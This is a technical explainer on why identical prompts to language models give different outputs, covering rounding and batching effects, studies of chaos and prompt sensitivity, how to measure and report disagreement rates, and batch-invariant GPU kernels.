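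Islam and colleagues increased ε in tiny steps and recorded how much the final vector changed at each step. The median change was exactly zero, while the average amplification factor ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. In the rounding program, the rare jumps exactly offset the steps with no change, so the average factor is still 2. The models' averages are far above 615, which suggests that their jumps are more than the delayed effect of the input change. One changed bit in an early layer can alter the rounding in later layers, and those errors add up.

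The very large factors still say little about the text, because they come from dividing a small jump by a far smaller step. The jumps themselves were tiny, and so was their effect on the margins:

| Model | Prompts | Largest movement of the final vector | Mean margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 harmful requests | 0.00029 | 0.6196 | 0.6196 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 factual questions | 0.00034 | 0.9767 | 0.9767 |
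| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful requests | 0.00010 | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 factual questions | 0.0146 | 0.5351 | 0.5035 |

In three of the four rows, the mean and smallest margins over the sweep agree to four decimal places. In the fourth they differ by about 0.03, small compared with a margin of 0.5. These are totals for whole sets of prompts, so a single prompt may have moved more, but there is no sign in them that ordinary prompts were close to flipping.

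In another experiment, Islam and colleagues altered the input vector of the prompt about France until the top two logits were almost equal. They then recorded which token had the highest logit at each point on a surrounding grid, with steps of 10⁻¹⁰ in two directions. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the grid broke up into between 779 and 866 separate regions. If a straight line had divided the two tokens, fewer than 1% of neighbouring points would have differed. The pattern was just as fragmented on a grid that included the least sensitive direction, where exact arithmetic would give almost no change, so rounding must be responsible.

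The 16% therefore describes the area around a near-tie that the researchers built, not the rate at which a model's tokens flip in general. The flip condition already implies that even the smallest disturbance can change the winner at an exact tie. The grid also shows that the boundary between two tokens is ragged at this scale, so nobody can predict from one point which token will win at the next.

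The step added to the input also has no counterpart on a real server. Identical prompts enter the first layer as identical vectors, because the model looks up each token's vector in a table. The differences arise later, in the reductions, and in BF16 they are far larger than 10⁻¹⁰. Islam and colleagues nevertheless write that their findings explain the failure rates of 23% to 31% that other researchers reported for multi-agent systems. They did not test such a system, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

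They also propose averaging as a remedy. A single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave a factor above 900, although exact arithmetic allows at most about 615. The average over 100 slightly shifted inputs was close to 600, which supports the view that the excess was rounding noise. This shows averaging correcting a measurement of sensitivity, but they did not test whether it also prevents token flips. Running a hundred passes per token would also take much more computation.

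### What "chaos" means

In mathematics, chaos is a property of a fixed rule that is applied again and again to its own result. A chaotic system stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle, and drives nearby starting points apart exponentially. If two starting points differ by δ₀, then after t steps they differ by about

δ₀ · e^(λt)

until the gap is as large as the system allows. The number λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*. If it is positive, tiny differences grow. A gap that doubles at every step, for instance, has λ = 0.69 and grows from one ten-millionth to 1 in 24 steps.

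Language models do not fit this definition well. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that Lyapunov exponents describe long-run behaviour, whereas one pass through a model has only about 6 to 100 layers, each with its own weights. Researchers can measure growth over those layers, but the result is a finite-time version of the exponent. Text generation can run for much longer, but its state is the whole context, which grows with each token and so never returns to an earlier state. Even when a model keeps generating the same sentence, its state repeats only if the state is defined as the most recent tokens.

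Islam and colleagues use "chaotic" to describe a regime within a single pass, so they did not test for chaos in the strict sense. Two other 2026 studies came closer to such a test by examining repeated steps.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) used greedy decoding on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They added random vectors with a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's input vectors and compared pairs of runs. In about 90% of pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their internal states could shrink, which gives a negative exponent. Then one token differed, and the distance rose sharply.

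The flip condition predicts this. A disturbance changes a whole token if it exceeds the threshold and otherwise leaves the text unchanged. An exponential curve fits such a jump poorly. Jaca and colleagues say they can't robustly estimate the overall exponent because tokens are discrete, so they use the number of tokens before the first difference instead. They chose the size of the added vectors to make the runs diverge measurably, so their results can't show how often rounding alone would make them diverge.

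Jaca and colleagues show how a disturbance survives long enough to flip a token. They limited attention to a window of recent tokens and varied its length. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged, because nothing could carry the disturbance forward. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With windows of intermediate length, the altered prompt left the window before any token had flipped, and the runs never diverged. The delayed divergence returned only with long windows. In normal use, attention covers the whole prompt, so a disturbance there can still flip a token much later.

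In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) applies the strict test to a modified system. Normal decoding picks one token and feeds it back. Jones instead feeds back the average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the last, so the context doesn't grow. The system therefore has a fixed rule and a continuous state, so a Lyapunov exponent makes sense for it. Jones counts a run as chaotic if the estimated exponent exceeds 0.001 and the state does not repeat with a period of up to 32 steps.

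By that test, temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models without experts that Jones ran across a range of temperatures. In four longer sweeps, the chaos appeared only at temperatures from about 0.6 to 1.9. At temperature zero, the averaged vector becomes the vector of the top token, except at exact ties. The state can then take only finitely many values, so it must eventually repeat, which rules out chaos.

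At a small temperature, how strongly this loop amplifies a difference depends on the margin between the top two tokens. If only two tokens compete, one factor in the amplification is p₁p₂/T, where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities at temperature T. At T = 0.1, this factor is about 0.0001 for a margin of 1.15 and about 2.5 for a margin of 0.01. The same loop can therefore suppress a difference at one step and amplify it at another.

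Jones then changed only how the software grouped runs into batches. In 64-bit arithmetic, this changed the leading tokens in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. When Jones kept the matrix shapes fixed, every repeated run matched bit for bit. Chaotic behaviour thus amplified rounding differences, while periodic behaviour mostly damped them. In BF16 this contrast disappeared, because nearly all runs, including the periodic ones, separated within a step or two.

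Feeding back averages also made answers less stable than ordinary decoding. Jones gave two models 96 additions each, running each addition first alone and then in a batch with three others. With averaged feedback at temperatures where the models answered poorly, batching changed 56% of one model's answers and 55% of the other's. With greedy decoding, it changed none of the first model's answers and 10 of the second's 96. In an exploratory test, Jones removed the accumulated rounding difference before every averaged step. The share of changed answers fell from 47% to 0.8% in one model and from 41% to zero in the other, which suggests that most of the changes came from rounding differences carried forward from step to step.

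Chaos in Jones's loop does not seem to predict errors in ordinary text generation. Across 4,000 multiplication problems, one model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but those problems were also harder, and the gap vanished once Jones controlled for difficulty. The strict result therefore applies to systems that feed continuous values back into a model. In greedy decoding, thin margins and feeding whole tokens back into the model are enough to explain the divergence.

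### Why a changed word is a different problem

Exact arithmetic cannot remove sensitivity to wording, because changing a word changes the numbers the computation starts from. This change is also much larger than a rounding error. According to Jones, the two most distant token vectors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, are 1.21 apart, so replacing one token can move the input more than 2,000 times as far as the largest disturbance that Jaca and colleagues added to their model. Most replacements swap tokens that are closer together, but a rewording may replace several tokens, add new ones or shift the positions of later tokens.

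The flip condition still holds for rewordings, but d is much larger. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that changing the prompt template shifted the log probability of the correct answer by 2.49 on average in one model. That is a factor of about 12 in probability, compared with about 1.13 for the rounding step in the near-tie. The toy customer-service agent gave "look up the order" a probability of 63.7%. If a rewording divided that by 12, it would fall to about 5%, and another action would have to come first. A margin that protects an answer from rounding may therefore not protect it from a rewording. A rewording can also change the first token of the answer, so it doesn't need thousands of tokens to take effect.

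### Paraphrases inside the model

Liu and Chu try to explain wording sensitivity with a formula from calculus. Let h₀ be the vector that represents a prompt at some layer, and h₁ the vector for a prompt with the same meaning. The *gradient* of the log probability at h₀ lists how quickly the log probability of a given next token changes in each direction. Its length is the steepest rate of change. For a small move, the change in log probability is roughly the gradient multiplied by the move, component by component, and added up. That sum can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so

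|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≲ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where y is the token in question and the double bars stand for length. If either factor on the right is close to zero, the two wordings give the token nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 prompt templates. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the two vectors rose from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this, so the upper bound grew across the layers, as it did in all the other models.

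Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier that they trained to sort small pictures into ten categories. Through most of its layers, its representations of pictures in the same category moved closer together. They argue that language models lack this clustering and have to learn each wording separately, and that training may not fit all wordings equally well.

The measured distances don't fully support that contrast. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of 1 before comparing them, so only their directions counted. They cannot have done the same for the language models, because the reported distances exceed 2, the maximum for two vectors of length 1. Vectors in a language model tend to get longer from layer to layer, as each layer adds its output to what came before. If two vectors grow fiftyfold and the angle between them stays the same, so does the distance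 between them grow fiftyfold. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, Jones found that a change in one input vector grew at nearly the same rate as the whole internal state. Some of the growing distance between paraphrases may therefore come from longer vectors rather than a growing difference in how the model represents the paraphrases.

An effect can be small even when its upper bound is large. For example, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and a move of (4, −3) has length 5, so the bound allows a change of 2.5. The actual first-order change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, because the move is at a right angle to the gradient. A rising bound therefore allows wording to have a larger effect, but the actual effect may not grow. Even if the log probabilities change, the answer stays the same as long as the most likely token at each step does.

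The formula isn't a guarantee in the other direction either, because it treats the model as a straight line near h₀. Liu and Chu acknowledge that this may introduce errors. The approximation is accurate only for small moves, and a distance of 70 does not seem small. A true limit would need a cap on the model's steepness everywhere between the two points, known as a Lipschitz bound.

The strongest evidence that the bound reflects how models actually behave is its correlation with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another. Within each model family, models with higher bounds tended to have higher scores. But the comparison covered only two or three models per family, and these also differed in size.

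Liu and Chu then intervened directly. They ran one version of a prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the other version, and let the remaining layers finish. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, on a set of science questions, the average difference in log probability fell as follows:

| Where they replaced the vector | Average difference in log probability |
|---|---|
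| No replacement | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 |

The same pattern held for all 11 models and all four tests. It shows that the difference between the vectors affects the output, as Liu and Chu say. But some reduction was almost inevitable, because the replacement makes one run's computation partly identical to the other's. If they had replaced the vectors at every position, the remaining layers would have had identical inputs and the difference would have been zero. The 0.73 that remained presumably came from other positions in the prompt, which later layers still use through attention. The experiment locates the difference, but it doesn't show that training a model to bring paraphrases closer together would make its answers more reliable.

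The choice of templates probably inflates the measured differences. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:" or ask the model to reply with A, B, C or D. Others stop after the last option, so a model could reasonably start its reply with a word such as "The". This lowers the probability of the correct letter even if the model would go on to choose the right option. The same problem affects Liu and Chu's finding that, in all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the logits than the question did, because a template that changes the expected form of the reply will have a large effect on the first token.

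Liu and Chu also compared smaller edits by how far they moved the vectors. Typing errors usually moved them furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation. Replacing up to three words with synonyms moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to how the software splits text into tokens, because a misspelled word often breaks into different fragments, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. An edit that a human reader would hardly notice can therefore change the model's input more than a synonym does.

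## Measuring how often identical requests disagree

How often identical requests disagree depends on what counts as a disagreement. On one server, changes in load altered the text of 60% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems, but the final number in only 2.5% of them. Anyone who quotes a rate therefore has to say what they compared, under which conditions and over how many runs.

### A procedure

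1. Fix the token sequence, the model version, every request setting, the output limit and the program that extracts the final answer from the text.
2. Run each prompt under reference conditions, then again with nothing changed.
3. Change the load, the batch, the use of the prefix cache and the hardware, one at a time.
4. Save the text, the extracted answer and the score from every run, along with the log probabilities if the server returns them.
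5. Compare the texts, the answers and the scores separately.

The limit on output length and the program that extracts the final answer can change a score much more than rounding does. Verma ran the open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed only the output limit. Accuracy was 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 0.08% with a limit of 8, which cut off every answer. Verma also scored one saved set of outputs with three extraction programs, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

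If another language model grades the answers, it can add its own variation. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) notes that such graders are now standard even in safety evaluations, where a pass or fail may decide whether a system is deployed. Running the grader again on saved answers separates the grader's variation from that of the model under test.

A server may also accept a setting and ignore it. DeepSeek's documentation says that setting the temperature has no effect on its reasoning model and causes no error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that the same prompt, sent to that model twice at temperature zero, produced the same correct answer by two different derivations. By contrast, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that one Gemini 3 Pro endpoint at a temperature of 0.7 gave identical results in over 99% of runs until the researchers also set top-p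 below 1. A simple check for an ignored temperature setting is to raise it and see whether the outputs become more varied.

Xin and colleagues test the deliberate changes with 26 comparisons. Two rerun the same batch, fourteen change the other requests in it, four move the request to another row, and six change how much of the prompt comes from the prefix cache. In each comparison, they check whether the first 16 log probabilities match bit for bit.

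### What to count

Suppose five runs of the question "What is 6 × 7?" return "The answer is 42." twice, and "It is 42.", "The answer is 48." and "The answer is 36." once each. The runs contain four distinct texts, three distinct answers and two distinct scores, right and wrong. Comparing answers misses differences in wording, and comparing scores also misses differences between wrong answers.

| Measure | How to compute it | Effect of adding runs |
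|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct outputs | Count the different texts among all runs of one prompt | Stays the same or rises |
| Divergence point | Find the first token at which any two runs differ | Stays the same or moves earlier |
| Share of items whose answer changes | Count the prompts with more than one extracted answer and divide by the number of prompts | Stays the same or rises |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | Score the whole test once per run and measure the spread of those scores | Becomes a more reliable estimate |

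For R runs with accuracies a₁ to a_R and mean ā, the standard deviation is

s = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (R − 1) )

The first three measures depend on the number of runs, so a rate from three runs is not comparable with one from twelve. *PromptResponse* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues that includes the number of runs, N, in the names of its measures. TARr@N is the share of items on which all N raw outputs match, and TARa@N is the share on which all N extracted answers match.

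Yuan and colleagues recommend a more sensitive measure for finding the causes of disagreement. They record how much the probability of the chosen token varies between configurations, at every position before the outputs diverge. This probability varies at nearly every position, while the chosen token rarely changes.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random therefore had at most a 7.8% chance of matching.

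All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other eight in "New York City". If the outputs had ended there, 0.8% would have differed from the most common one. At 1,000 tokens, more than 92% did. A disagreement rate therefore means little unless the output length is also given.

When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs matched, which links the variation to batching. But the lab tested only one prompt on one model, so the experiment can't show how many distinct outputs other prompts would produce.

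### Twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues covered many more prompts. They used greedy decoding to run two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models on AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran every model on every test in all twelve combinations of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

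The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the twelve configurations, in percentage points, and the share of MATH500 problems on which the text diverged.

| Model | Type | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | MATH500 texts that diverged, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 100% |
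| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 77.6% |

FP32 can still give different texts for identical requests, despite the zeros reported for it. For the first model in the table, none of the 30 AIME texts diverged under FP32, but 24% of those on the hardest programming set did. The paper's appendix gives a divergence rate of 5.8% for this model's FP32 texts on MATH500, while the main text gives 2.2%.

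The standard deviation of 9.15 points is probably higher than a larger experiment would find. If the 30 answers varied independently, the standard deviation of accuracy could not exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and it would reach that level only if the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem. So either changing the configuration moves many answers together, or these twelve runs happened to spread unusually widely. Estimates from smaller groups of runs vary greatly. Changing only the batch size gave a standard deviation of 13.47 points on four L40S GPUs and 3.33 on two, with three runs in each group.

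### Three levels of load

Xin and colleagues kept the hardware fixed and changed only the load. They ran GSM8K through SGLang with 8 problems in progress at a time, then 64, then all 1,319 at once. They counted a problem as changed if any of the three runs differed.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose text changed | 790 (59.9%) | 484 (36.7%) |
| Problems whose answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
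| Correct answers at the three loads | 1,236, 1,239 and 1,240 | 1,249, 1,252 and 1,248 |

Accuracy scores don't reflect most of the changed answers. For each model, the best and worst totals differ by only four problems, or 0.3 percentage points, because some answers became right while others became wrong, and some may have changed from one wrong answer to another. A researcher comparing models could ignore that difference, but a company whose customers expect the same answer to the same question would care about the 33 problems.

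SGLang's deterministic mode, run as a control, gave identical text at all three loads. The experiment also shows why bitwise and text differences need separate tests. With standard settings, SGLang failed nine of the 26 bitwise comparisons on Llama-3.1-70B and five of the 26 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet load changed more of the Qwen model's text.

### Why reasoning models and small tests vary most

Reasoning models don't seem to have noisier arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that token probabilities varied to a similar degree in different models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax formula predicts this pattern, because a small shift δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.125 moves a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1.

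Reasoning models are less repeatable because their much longer answers contain more near-ties where a token can flip. On AIME'24 in BF16, answer length had an average standard deviation across configurations of about 9,200 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with about 210 for the ordinary Qwen model. The test may also explain part of the difference in how much accuracy varies, because a problem that a model always gets wrong adds nothing to the variation, and ordinary models may fail most of AIME'24 in every configuration. On MATH500, the gap between the two types of model is much smaller.

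Accuracy varies more between runs on a small test because each answer is a larger share of the score. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of being right on each problem in a fifth of the test, and its results on the rest never change. With N problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy is then √(0.2 × 0.25/N).

| Problems in the test | Effect of one changed answer | Standard deviation if a fifth are coin tosses |
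|---|---|---|
| 30 (AIME'24) | 3.33 points | 4.1 points |
| 500 (MATH500) | 0.20 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 0.08 points | 0.6 points |

A 2-point improvement on AIME'24 from a single greedy run in BF16 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. If researchers have enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues advise them to sample at a temperature above zero, repeat the test many times and report the mean with error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

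*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a related argument by Miller against testing at temperature zero. The example is a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Those probabilities have a variance of 1/12, and sampling each question many times estimates them closely. Greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4. The test then needs three times as many questions for the same precision, and repeating the greedy run does not help. This argument is about estimating a model's ability, so an operator whose product will run at temperature zero still has to measure how it behaves there.

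### Commercial interfaces in 2026

Measurements from 2026 still find variation in commercial services at temperature zero. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports the largest gap between commercial and local models. It covers 4,104 experiments with eight models and five providers, using greedy decoding and fixed seeds. Models behind commercial interfaces reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. The gap is consistent with the effects of shared batches, but differences between the models or their output lengths could also contribute.

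*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports the number of distinct outputs as a fraction of runs. At temperature zero, this fraction was about 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B. It can never be zero, because ten identical outputs still count as one distinct output and score 0.1. The 0.09 may therefore reflect very little variation. Average vocabulary overlap was high, at 0.89 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 means that two outputs use exactly the same set of words.

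Variation in wording need not change what an agent does. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* counted the distinct sequences of actions that agents took over five runs of each of 20 questions:

| Model | Average distinct sequences at temperature 0 | At temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |

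Changing the temperature had little effect on GPT-5's outputs, as would happen if its endpoint largely ignored the setting. The results for Claude and Gemini look perfectly stable but cover only 20 questions. These models are also older, and outsiders can't run the same test on newer ones that reject a temperature setting.

### When every run agrees

If no run disagrees, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose each run has a chance r of differing from the reference output, and the runs are independent. The chance that none of n runs differs is

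(1 − r)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time. Solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent runs without a disagreement | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An operator who sees no disagreements in 300 runs can claim a disagreement rate of at most about 1%. Claude and Gemini were tested on only 20 questions, so up to about 14% of similar questions could still produce more than one sequence of actions over five runs.

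The Feynman prompt shows how easily a small test can miss a real difference. If eight in every 1,000 runs differ at token 103, then 20 independent runs stopped at that token have an 85% chance of all matching, and 300 runs still have a 9% chance of all matching.

The bound applies only to the prompts in the test and others like them. Running one prompt 300 times bounds the disagreement rate for that prompt, while running 300 randomly chosen prompts twice each bounds the average rate across the population they were drawn from. A few prompts in that population may still vary constantly.

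Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a server uses one kernel for batches of up to 16 requests and another for larger ones. An engineer sends a prompt 300 times at night, when it always runs alone. If the server has run-to-run determinism, all 300 outputs must match, so the last 299 runs add no information. None of the runs test the larger batches at noon, when the other kernel may round differently and change a token. The formula would return 1%, but the true rate at noon could be 100%.

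Operators can control the load and should test each range of batch sizes that the server handles. Customers, who can't control it, should spread their requests randomly over many hours and days. Requests sent within the same minute may share the same conditions, so counting periods is safer than counting requests. To bound the share of periods with a changed answer at 5%, a customer needs 59 independent periods with no changed answers. Testing has to start again whenever the GPU model or software version changes.

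### What to report

Many papers omit information needed to repeat these measurements. In the study that Verma cites, Pape and colleagues also surveyed 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the program that served the model.

*Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a reporting standard for research articles and their replication packages. Its central principle is to treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. In the paper's example, a model classifies the sentiment of company filings. If some classifications change when the requests are repeated, the results of a regression that uses them can change too, so researchers need to trace the variation through to their final conclusions.

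*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for software engineering research. The table combines the checklist's main items with the hardware and load conditions that Yuan, Xin and their colleagues showed to be important.

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version and any snapshot identifier |
| Request | Exact prompt, including any text that software inserts, plus temperature, other settings, seed and output limit |
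| Time | Date and time of every run |
| Serving conditions | Software versions, number format, GPU type and count, and batch size or load, where known |
| Runs | Number of runs, how the researchers chose them, and the rule for stopping |
| Scoring | Extraction program and any grading model, with its settings |
| Variation | Distinct texts, divergence points, changed answers and standard deviation of accuracy |

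A replication also needs a definition of success. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) argues that insisting on bit-identical output "makes little sense in the age of GPU-based models" and proposes a standard called ε-reproducibility instead. Dropping the bit-identical requirement is sound advice for commercial interfaces, where Coqueret and colleagues also consider exact reproduction generally impossible. The argument is too broad for local models, since Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs on GPUs.

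*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes that researchers set acceptable margins in advance. For example, a replication's accuracy might have to fall within two standard deviations of the original mean, with similar limits for the spread, the share of items that change and any later regression results. The accuracy margin alone is a weak check on a small test. With the 9.15-point standard deviation that Yuan and colleagues measured on AIME'24, a replication could score 18 points above or below the original mean and still pass.

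## Making the arithmetic independent of the batch and the hardware

A server can return the same bits for a request under any load if every kernel adds that request's numbers in an order that depends only on the request. The kernels can still make rounding errors, as long as the errors are the same each time. This is usually slower, because fast kernels adapt the order of addition to the amount of work. Only kernels that contain reductions need changing, chiefly RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

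### RMSNorm

RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard size, which stops the numbers from growing out of control from layer to layer. For a vector x with n entries, it computes

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

where the weights w come from training and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reduction is the sum of squares.

Suppose a GPU has 100 cores and each token's vector has 4,096 entries. If the batch contains 200 tokens, each core can take two whole vectors and add up the squares in each. If the batch contains 10 tokens, that method leaves 90 cores idle, so a fast kernel may divide each vector among ten cores and combine the ten partial sums. The order of addition for a token then depends on how many other tokens are in the batch.

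The invariant version always gives a whole vector to one core. *Notes & Learnings* (2025), a commentary on Thinking Machines Lab's post, explains that a larger batch only means each core processes more vectors in turn. A small batch leaves some cores idle, but it also requires little work. A programmer who needs small batches to run faster could divide every vector among ten cores at all batch sizes, but large batches would then go through a combining step they don't need.

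### Matrix multiplication

The invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction throughout, whereas a fast library adapts its tiles, instructions and splits to the batch. Each core adds up all the terms of its own tile. In vLLM's batch-invariant code, for example, each copy of the program computes one tile and goes through the terms in a fixed order. More requests add more tiles without changing the sums inside any of them. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's version of these multiplications.

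Split-K can also be batch-invariant if the number of segments depends only on the length of the sum and the kernel combines them in a fixed order. For the earlier sum of 123 and seven 0.4s, a kernel that always uses two segments returns 125 at any load. It still keeps more cores busy on small batches than an unsplit sum does.

### Attention

Two things can change how an attention kernel groups the contributions it adds up.

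One cause of variation in attention is the boundary between cached and new tokens, which led to five blocks instead of four in Thinking Machines Lab's example of 128 tokens. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts fixes this, because the kernel then reads one continuous sequence and always makes the same four blocks.

The other is the number of splits. Always using four splits makes the grouping independent of the other requests, but it still depends on how many tokens the kernel processes together. Suppose the server generates the 1,000th token of a conversation, then later recomputes it during the prefill of a 1,024-token prompt. In the second case, the 1,000th token doesn't attend to the 24 tokens after it, but the kernel still bases its splits on all 1,024.

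| How the kernel splits | Groups when decoding token 1,000 | Groups for token 1,000 in a 1,024-token prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Four splits | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| Splits of 256 tokens | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

With a fixed split size, the number of splits grows with the text, but the boundaries stay in place. Long texts, which have the most work to divide, still use many cores. Prefill and decode must also use the same attention kernel, or two kernels that add numbers in the same order.

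### Invariant kernels on a real server

Replacing these kernels is not enough if the software around them still chooses kernels or settings based on the batch. Xin and colleagues point out that an invariant kernel fixes the order of addition only after the software has chosen the kernel and its settings. They therefore fix the information that determines this choice, and never assume that two kernels give the same result.

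Engineers also can't assume that a published kernel is batch-invariant. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), an audit of released kernels, confirmed violations in at least half of the attention kernels to which its test applied. It confirmed violations in fewer than half of the kernels for linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. Gond and colleagues also object that operators have to maintain a second set of kernels solely for determinism.

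If the server pads every batch to a fixed shape, its kernels need only a weaker property. *CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel *position-invariant* if reordering the requests in such a batch reorders the results without changing their bits. Many fast kernels already have this property, so the server can keep using them. The exceptions are ring all-reduce and attention with splits.

### One summation tree for any number of GPUs

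Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can depend on the number of GPUs, because tensor parallelism divides some sums among them. Zhang and colleagues solve this with tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK), which follow the same pattern of pairwise additions however many GPUs share the work.

The drawing shows the pattern for the sum of 123 and seven 0.4s, rounded to three significant digits after each addition. The brackets show which terms each GPU holds.

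```
                      126
           ┌───────────┴───────────┐
          124                     1.6
     ┌─────┴─────┐           ┌─────┴─────┐
    123         0.8         0.8         0.8
  ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐
 123   0.4   0.4   0.4   0.4   0.4   0.4   0.4

[                    GPU 1                    ]   one GPU
[        GPU 1        ] [        GPU 2        ]   two GPUs
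[  GPU 1  ] [  GPU 2  ] [  GPU 3  ] [  GPU 4  ]   four GPUs
```

A single GPU does all seven additions. With two GPUs, the first computes 124, the second computes 1.6, and the all-reduce adds them. With four, each GPU does one addition and the all-reduce does the remaining three. The additions and their rounding are the same in all three cases, so the result is always 126.

In a real kernel, each leaf of the tree is the partial result from one tile of terms. Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that the tree is the same for any power-of-two number of GPUs, if each GPU gets an equal, consecutive share of the tiles. The claim is trivial for one GPU. With C GPUs, the top addition combines the results from the first C/2 GPUs and the other C/2. Each half is a smaller tree on half as many GPUs, for which the claim already holds.

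The kernel can compute the tree without storing every leaf. It keeps one partial sum for each level, and when a second arrives at the same level, it adds the two and moves the total up a level, like carrying a digit in binary counting. If the number of tiles isn't a power of two, the kernel first adds small groups of tiles in order, and each group's sum becomes a leaf. For example, a sum of 6,144 terms in tiles of 256 has 24 tiles, and adding them in threes gives eight leaves.

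In each standard layer, only the last matrix multiplication in attention and the last one in the feed-forward network need the new kernel. The others compute each output entry entirely on one GPU, so ordinary batch-invariant kernels are enough. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their own all-reduce, because the tree option in NVIDIA's communication library uses a tree only between machines and adds in a chain across the GPUs within each machine.

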